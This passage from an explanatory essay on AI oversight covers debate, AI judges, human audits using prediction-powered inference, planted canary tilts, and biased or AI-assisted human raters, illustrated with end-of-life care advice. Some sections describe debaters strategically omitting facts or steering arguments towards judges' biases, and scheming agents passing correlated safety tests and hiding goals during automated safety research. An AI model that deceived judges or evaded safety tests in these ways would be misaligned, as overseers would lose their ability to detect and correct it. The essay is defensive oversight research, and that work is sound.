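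Replacing the human judge with an AI seems risky too. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

### When both debaters share the tilt

Two copies of the same model can still have a useful debate. Both human experiments used such pairs, and accuracy rose. If one copy leaves out a fact because it would hurt its case, the other is well placed to recognise the fact's importance and raise it.

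The protection fails when both copies overlook the importance of something. If the model does not consider the distress of patients when nurses lighten their sedation, the debater arguing for comfort care may never mention it. In the calculation above, a debater gained by leaving something out when the opponent missed the omission more than half of the time, and a shared blind spot makes that more likely.

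If the debaters could choose their own sides, both might argue for longer treatment. Assigning sides guarantees that someone argues for comfort care, but the two arguments may not be equally good. Earlier work by Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs. If a tilted model argues better for longer treatment, judges who hear both sides might choose longer treatment in 55% of balanced cases, which would halve the 10-point tilt but not remove it.

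Judges can also share a bias. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute argues in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's systematic errors. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, but warns that they can amplify errors the jurors share. For example, if a common bias leaves each of five otherwise independent jurors with a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

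In experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI juries benefited from variety among their judges. The researchers gave some judges a correct general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

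### The case against: automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped to propose debate, make the fullest case against relying on AI to check AI. They write about automated safety research rather than everyday rating. In the plan they examine, AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe. If the evidence looks good, developers deploy that generation and use it to study the one after.

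Each step produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent sabotages the research.

The errors that survive review are mostly the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of one half but only 20% of the other. After one review, 45 errors remain, and 40 of them are the kind reviewers usually miss. After a second review, about 32 remain, almost all of that kind. Training agents on reviewers' approval likewise removes mainly the errors that reviewers notice.

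AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Agents can produce research faster than people can review it, and future agents may use arguments that no human can follow.

Another reason is that evidence from related agents is correlated. Suppose a safe agent always passes a test and a scheming agent passes half the time. Researchers who start with a 50% probability of scheming would lower it to about 0.1% after ten independent passes. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming agent pass every one, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. Researchers who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold, even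 if they ran every test correctly.

Existing oversight methods don't handle safety assessments well. Debate can break a claim into a chain of deductions, so a judge may be able to reject the claim by finding one faulty step. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that depend on one another in complicated ways. It can be wrong even if every result is sound, in which case a debater has no faulty result to point to.

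Repeated research corrects shared mistakes in many fields. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't depend on this process, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

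Bowkis and colleagues see two options. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it does without being able to judge the harder task. Or researchers could develop oversight methods that account for correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that only experts can judge, so that the experts' answers provide a standard.

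Their argument is about the future, and they don't estimate how often such failures will occur. They accept that human research also contains undetected errors and that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

Only part of the case applies to rating end-of-life advice. A developer who discovers a 10-point tilt can usually withdraw the model and retrain it, although patients may already have received its advice. Raters also compare two answers at a time rather than combining hundreds of studies into one probability, so correlated evidence matters mainly to the people who audit the model. The argument about reviewers' weaknesses applies in full, because someone who reviews individual answers can't see a tilt.

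### Facts, values and changed preferences

A tilt in values might never come to light, unlike an error in safety research, which could be exposed by the terrible harm it causes. If the model, the assistant and the overseers all believe that one in three patients like the man on the ventilator leaves hospital alive, but the real figure is one in five, hospital records will contradict them. But if they all give survival slightly too much weight compared with suffering, no record can show it.

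The Google DeepMind researchers behind the fact-checking experiments argue that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human values, because an action isn't in line with those values if no person would endorse it even under the best conditions. They accept that a particular group of raters can still misjudge its own values, for example under time pressure.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't establish which of their judgements to trust. Suppose a panel of physicians favours longer treatment in 50% of balanced cases in January. The panel then works for six months with an assistant that leans towards longer treatment, and in July the physicians favour longer treatment in 57% of such cases, even when they judge alone. Both figures reflect human judgements, so the DeepMind researchers' definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Vicente and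 colleagues found that medical students kept part of an AI's bias after its help ended.

The July figure could be right even though an AI influenced it. The physicians may have learned something true from the assistant, such as that more patients recover than they had thought. In the online discussion with his critic, Christiano suggested that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the past few centuries may have altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will.

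To help distinguish learning from drift, researchers could randomly assign physicians to an assistant that leans towards longer treatment or one that leans equally far towards comfort care, and later have both groups judge cases without AI. If both groups ended near 57%, the physicians would probably have learned something from the cases or from facts that both assistants supplied. If one group ended at 57% and the other at 43%, the assistant's lean would have determined which way their views moved.

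Even then, the result wouldn't prove that 50% was right. But the researchers could tell the physicians what had happened and ask whether they still endorsed their new views. If a physician learned that the assistant with the opposite tilt would probably have led them to the opposite view, they would have a good reason to reconsider.

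## Keeping part of the signal independent of the assistant

Developers can protect part of the correction signal by having people judge some cases without the assistant. In an unaided check, a person sees no AI output about the case except the output they are judging. Checking every case this way would give up the assistant's help, so it is more practical to check a random sample and use the results to correct the judgments on the rest.

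In the worked model, an unaided check sets λ to 0, so the target depends on people's own bias (h) and no longer on the assistant's shared tilt (ρ) or constant lean (b). The drawback is that a small sample gives a less precise estimate, which raises d, the smallest gap that anyone can notice.

### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many cheap machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate an average, they take the AI's average over a large set of cases and subtract an estimate of its bias, which they call the rectifier:

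corrected average = AI's average on the large set − (AI's average on the audited cases − people's average on the audited cases).

Suppose the model under review writes end-of-life analyses that weigh both options without naming one, and its developers want to know how many favour longer treatment. An AI judge reads 10,000 analyses and classes 52% as favouring it, which suggests a tilt of only 2 points from an even split. The developers then draw another 400 at random and give them to the judge and an unaided panel. The judge again classes 52% as favouring longer treatment, but the panel classes 57% that way. The corrected figure is 52 − (52 − 57) = 57%, so the tilt is 7 points. A judge that mistakes a slight lean towards treatment for balance would make this kind of error.

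How precise the figure is depends on how often judge and panel disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 400 analyses, or 15%. In 40 of these the panel sees a lean towards longer treatment and the judge doesn't, and in 20 it is the other way round. The standard error is

√(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000) = √(0.1475/400 + 0.2496/10,000),

or about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 61%. The panel's 400 labels alone would have had a standard error of 2.5 points.

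Almost all of the remaining error comes from the audit, so having the AI judge read another 100,000 analyses would barely help. Reducing the audit's contribution to the standard error to half a percentage point requires 0.1475/0.005², or about 6,000, audited analyses. The table shows how much auditing is needed to detect a tilt, assuming the tilt must be twice the standard error, the judge reads enough analyses to make its own contribution negligible, and one person spends five minutes on each audited analysis.

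| Smallest tilt to detect | Human labels with the AI judge | Human labels alone | Reading time with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 375 | 625 | 31 hours |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 2,500 | 125 hours |
| 1 point | 6,000 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| Half a point | 24,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 hours |

Small tilts take many labels to detect, because halving the tilt quadruples the number needed. An audit of 400 analyses would often miss a tilt of 3.5 points, the level at which one of the loops in the worked model settled. Using a panel of five readers per analysis would also multiply the hours by five.

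Developers can still act before an audit gives a clear result. If they run a new audit every round and move the model only a fraction k of the way towards the corrected target each time, the audits' random errors partly cancel. With unbiased people, an audit error of 2 points and a k of 0.5, the model's tilt eventually settles into typically varying by 1.2 points around zero. Lowering k to 0.1 reduces this variation to about 0.5 points, but the original tilt then takes far more rounds to fade.

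The method works however bad the judge is, but it needs a random sample. If people audit mainly the cases that the assistant flags, the correction fits the flagged cases and may be wrong for the rest. Developers also can't use the same audited labels both to tune the judge and to measure its bias. The panel must work unaided, because Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored much better against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

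*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared the approach with an earlier one and found that the newer approach's error rates and intervals were valid, while the earlier method needed very strong assumptions for this. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original version can do worse than human labels alone when the AI's predictions are poor. In the example, this would happen once the judge and the panel disagreed on more than about a quarter of the analyses. The revised method gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less useful.

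An audit of this kind differs from reviewing individual cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, which examines aggregate data over days or weeks. Only systemic oversight can reveal a systematic bias, so asking case reviewers to be more careful cannot replace an audit.

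### How many human labels an AI judge can save

A better judge would disagree with the panel less and so reduce the number of human labels, but the saving has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method based on random sampling can stretch a set of human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the correct ones. They then show that r² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. However many verdicts such a judge gives, it can at most halve the number of human labels.

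Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the answer key on 90 of the 100 answers. Even if the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, it also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Here r² is 0.44, and the judge can replace at most 44% of the human labels.

In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the savings still didn't exceed the limit when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

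The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from two to four. This applies to the audit, because recognising which option an analysis favours is easier than deciding which option it should favour. If developers weight the judge's verdicts optimally, the factor in the example happens to be almost exactly two at 15% disagreement, and would be about five at 5%.

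A high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's average score by as much as 15 points. This bias can also differ greatly between models, so auditing the judge on last month's model doesn't show how biased it is on this month's. Developers would have to repeat the audit in every round.

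Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's bias in comparisons between answers can't be estimated from its verdicts alone, so the cost of human labels can't be saved that way. Suppose a judge consistently scores answers that favor longer treatment 0.4 higher than answers that favor comfort care. The higher-scoring answers may really be 0.4 better, or the two kinds may be equally good and the judge is biased by 0.4. Both explanations predict the same verdict on every possible pair, so more comparisons can't distinguish between them. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bias. Any score "debiased" this way therefore depends on an assumption about how quality and the suspected bias are related.

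Two methods can keep part of the signal independent of the assistant. The first uses a small set of trusted human labels to test whether a proposed correction helps. With at least ten labels, the test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the sample is small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The second shows the judge the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one, so any difference in its verdicts must come from the style.

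Paired versions could reveal whether the judge prefers analyses favouring longer treatment because they seem more thorough, as in the alignment tampering experiments, where a bias was favoured because it came with higher quality. They can't isolate a bias in values, because changing an analysis's recommendation changes what the judge is supposed to assess. Developers still need labels from people for that.

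### Judging before the assistant does

To lower λ, overseers can also give their own verdict before they see the assistant's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this "pre-commitment" to protect against anchoring, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. In the loop with ρ = 0.8 and b = 3, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the final tilt from 3.5 points to 1.2.

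How far λ would fall in practice is uncertain. The participants who questioned a model about law and medicine also made a guess first, yet still moved a long way towards its answer.

Recording reviewers' first verdicts may therefore be more useful than the restraint that giving them places on reviewers. If developers store the verdicts from before and after reviewers see the assistant's help, they can use the first as an unaided check and the change from first to second to measure reliance during ordinary work. Developers could track this reliance, λ, from month to month and train the model on the first verdicts if it rose.

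Judging first takes time, because the overseer has to read all six pages before getting any help. Mitchell and colleagues also mention letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's view, and note early evidence that users may dislike systems that curb their over-reliance. Free choice would make the record unsuitable for an audit, because overseers would probably ask for help with the hardest cases, and the unaided verdicts would then come mostly from easy ones.

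Showing human judges evidence without a verdict also lowers λ, and it worked best in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments. But the assistant can still bias their judgments through what it leaves out.

### Assistants from other developers and fixed reference models

Using another company's model as the assistant probably lowers ρ, as intended, but it can also raise b. The outside model doesn't change when developers correct the model under review, so any bias it has continues to affect the oversight process.

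Suppose an in-house assistant, rebuilt from each new version of the model, has 80% of the model's tilt and no other lean. An outside assistant leans 6 points in the same direction and never changes. With a λ of 0.6 and a k of 0.5, a starting tilt of 10 points develops as follows:

| Assistant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, updated every round | 7.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0 |
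| Outside, never updated | 6.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The outside assistant looks better for two rounds but ends up worse. The comparison favors the in-house assistant by assuming that its b is zero, which nobody could be sure of. Still, it shows that using an assistant made by someone else is not enough, and that developers would also have to measure its bias.

Using several outside assistants helps if their biases run in different directions. Xu and colleagues measured biases in fifteen judges, including small models from Meta and Alibaba and a cheap version of Google's Gemini. The Meta and Alibaba models preferred whichever answer came first, by 0.35 and 1.08 on the scale of the scores, while the Gemini model preferred the second answer by 1.30. In a panel of the three, these biases would nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.04 toward the first answer. But all three preferred elaborately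 worded answers, by 1.78, 1.45 and 1.32, so the panel would still have a large average bias of 1.52 toward that style.

Wahi says research on AI judges has found errors in the same directions across model families, which suggests that style is the more typical case. However, the leading models that Xu and colleagues tested showed no preference for elaborate wording, so a stronger judge would help more with this bias than a mixed panel of weak ones. No one seems to have tested whether combining judges from different developers reduces a bias in values.

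A fixed reference model is one that developers keep unchanged and use to measure every new version. As with the unchanged assistant in the worked model, its whole lean counts as b. This makes it a poor guide to the right answer, but it may still accurately measure change between versions. If it understates every version's tilt by 4 points, a fall from 10 to 7 will appear as a fall from 6 to 3, so the 3-point improvement is correct even though both levels are wrong.

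Comparing versions of an assistant against a fixed reference relies on the reference's error staying the same. Dorner and colleagues' finding that a judge's bias varies with the model it evaluates gives reason to doubt that it will. Suppose the tilt fell from 10 points in the first version to 7 in the second. If the reference understated the first by 4 points and the second by only 1, it would show 6 points both times and hide the improvement. A fixed reference therefore needs its own human audits. Developers can also start each round of training from the initial model, which stopped traits from building up in most of the repeated preference-training runs.

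### Planting a known tilt

Developers can't learn from these measures whether their overseers would notice a bias, but they could test this by planting one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend hiding known errors, or "canaries", in the output that people review. Overseers who miss them may need a break, a different task or retraining.

A tilt has to be spread over many answers, so developers would need to plant it in a whole batch to test whether overseers notice. For each of 400 balanced cases, they could prepare one sound analysis favouring longer treatment and one favouring comfort care. They would then fill some batches with an even mix and others with 60% favouring longer treatment, and ask overseers which batches favour one side.

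Overseers can be compared with someone who simply counts recommendations. Suppose this person knows that 50% should be for longer treatment, and flags any batch in which more than 55% are. If each recommendation is drawn at random, they would catch about 98% of batches with a 10-point tilt, half of those with a 5-point tilt and 16% of those with a 2.5-point tilt. They would also flag about 2% of batches from an untilted model by chance. If overseers do much worse than this, their d is higher than the number of cases requires.

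Planted tilts should go in both directions, and some overseers should use the assistant while others work without it. Suppose unaided overseers catch 70% of the tilts in each direction, while those using the assistant catch 90% of the tilts towards comfort care but only 50% of those towards longer treatment. Both groups average 70%, so comparing only the averages would miss that the assistant makes overseers worse at catching tilts towards longer treatment, the bias it shares.

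Mitchell and colleagues propose another warning sign, a fall in how often overseers disagree with the AI. Disagreement may fall because the model has improved or because overseers have stopped checking. Catch rates would help distinguish the two. If overseers still catch planted tilts as often as before, the model has probably improved.

So far this proposal has no results. Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and report no catch rates, and there appear to be no published rates for planted tilts in values. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it. Overseers who know about the test may start counting recommendations, which would be welcome, but they may count only the kind that developers have planted before.

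### How independent are unaided people?

An audit replaces the assistant's tilt with the panel's own bias, h. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and prediction-powered inference does not correct for them. The 57% in the example is an estimate of what the panel would have said about all 10,000 analyses. If the panel reads balanced analyses as favouring treatment, developers will adjust a model that needs no correction. Using several panels with different backgrounds would at least show how much the estimate depends on who judges the analyses.

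People also can't judge some tasks well enough without help. In the DeepMind experiments, a majority vote raised the raters' accuracy to 80.6%, and practised individuals later reached 82.7%, both below the AI's 87.7%. Treating those raters' verdicts as the truth would often have marked the AI wrong when it was right.

Random mistakes harm an estimate of a tilt less than they harm individual verdicts, but they make the tilt look smaller. If 60% of analyses favour longer treatment and the panel misreads a quarter of the analyses on each side, it will report that 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% favour longer treatment. The panel then measures a tilt of 5 points from an even split instead of 10, even though it isn't biased towards either side.

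Some members of the "unaided" panel may also be secretly using AI. If a share of the labels comes from an AI that leans 10 points, the audit shifts by that share of 10 points, just as it would if λ equaled that share. The best measurement so far is reassuring. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to their work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate showed no clear rise in over three years. At that rate, an AI that leans 10 points would shift the audit by about 0.1 points.

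Use varied widely around the average. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. One heavy user on a panel of ten could supply a tenth of its labels. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and reading six-page medical analyses would be both. The study may also have missed some AI use, because it covered only ChatGPT and most participants regularly used other AI services.

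AI use can be far more common on other platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. It estimated that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If labels from Mechanical Turk came from AI at the same rate, the audit result would shift by 8 of the 10 points, and the audit would detect almost nothing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen AI-written ones.

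Asking people not to use AI may be enough in some places. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it and found no sign that they had. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because it lowered the quality of the answers. The risk of losing payment is little deterrent. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions that clearly forbade AI. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen, and an audit would mostly collect such answers. These figures all describe online workers. Clinicians might behave differently, and developers could have a small expert panel work in a supervised room.

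Supervision can't remove what people have already learned from an AI. The medical students kept making an AI's mistakes after its help ended, when they were unaided by any ordinary definition. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs, and they recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. These measures should help people keep their skills, but it is less clear that they would undo a change in how someone weighs survival against suffering.

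Auditors who have never used the assistant are a safer choice, though they are getting harder to find. In a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues, about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Someone new to a particular assistant may still have spent years with a similar model. Developers could also collect a large set of unaided verdicts for later comparison before they introduce an assistant. The assistant can't influence those verdicts, but they will gradually become outdated as treatments and survival rates change.
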